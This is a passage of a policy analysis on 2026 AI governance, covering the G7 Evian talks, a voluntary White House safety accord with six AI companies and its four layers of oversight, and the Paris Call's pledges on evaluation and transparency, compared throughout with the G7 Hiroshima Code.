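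At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June, the heads of several AI companies met with national leaders and proposed a different approach. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. OpenAI's head of global affairs said afterwards that leaders from other countries had accepted that the United States could take the lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the meeting produced no binding commitments and describes it as more of a conversation than a negotiation.

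Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends taking up the companies' proposal with two changes. Governments and civil society would help to write the standards, which would also cover matters such as competition, and governments would enforce the result. The article has two financial precedents for this. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, can blacklist countries that do too little about money laundering. National regulators enforce the capital rules that the Basel Committee wrote for banks after the 2008 crisis. (The article dates the committee itself to that period, but central banks founded it in 1974.)

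These bodies are better models than the article makes clear, because both began with nonbinding texts and still have no power to legislate. Governments made the bodies' standards binding by writing them into national rules and by making it hard for other countries to refuse them. The article does not mention the Hiroshima Code, an existing G7 standard for AI developers that members could have made binding in the same way.

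The United States kept to voluntary arrangements during 2026. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing advanced AI models because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. He later signed a version that Fortune (2026) describes as a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

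- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

The signatories of the voluntary safety pact between Trump and AI CEOs accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but Trump called the pact morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. He compared it to a constitution and was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define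 the scope and scale of their own oversight.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Each is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

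Unlike the Hiroshima arrangement, the accord includes an outside check, and its members include Meta and xAI, which have never submitted a Hiroshima report. But the auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves publishing their findings. News accounts of the accord describe no connection with the Hiroshima Code. The companies could create one by stating in their next Hiroshima reports who audited them and what the auditor concluded.

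The accord may also later influence the G7, as the 2023 White House commitments did. If the G7 revised the Hiroshima Code to ask all developers for external audits, it could cite the accord as a precedent that six large companies had already accepted. No government has announced such a plan.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the only one of the year's main pledges that acknowledges the Hiroshima process. Its signatories list the process, along with the Seoul commitments and the Evian meeting, among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. They promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, "building on existing frameworks". They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models and to supporting evaluation by qualified outsiders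 "where appropriate".

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris declaration on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which left the text open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The addition doesn't commit anyone to a particular check, but verification is what the Hiroshima framework most obviously lacks.

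Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are the four G7 countries on the Dutch list. The United States is not on it, although its treasury secretary joined the discussion, and neither Google nor Meta signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, which compared the OECD's questionnaire with EU law, complained that the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Mistral signed it, although its promised Hiroshima report was still missing.

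Publishing evaluation findings in a standard format would provide the results that the first Hiroshima reports left out. The OECD's website could host them, since it already has a common form and reports from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all signed in Paris. But the signatories do not mention the website or the OECD. They look to an international network of government AI-testing bodies to help make results comparable, so the new findings may well appear elsewhere.
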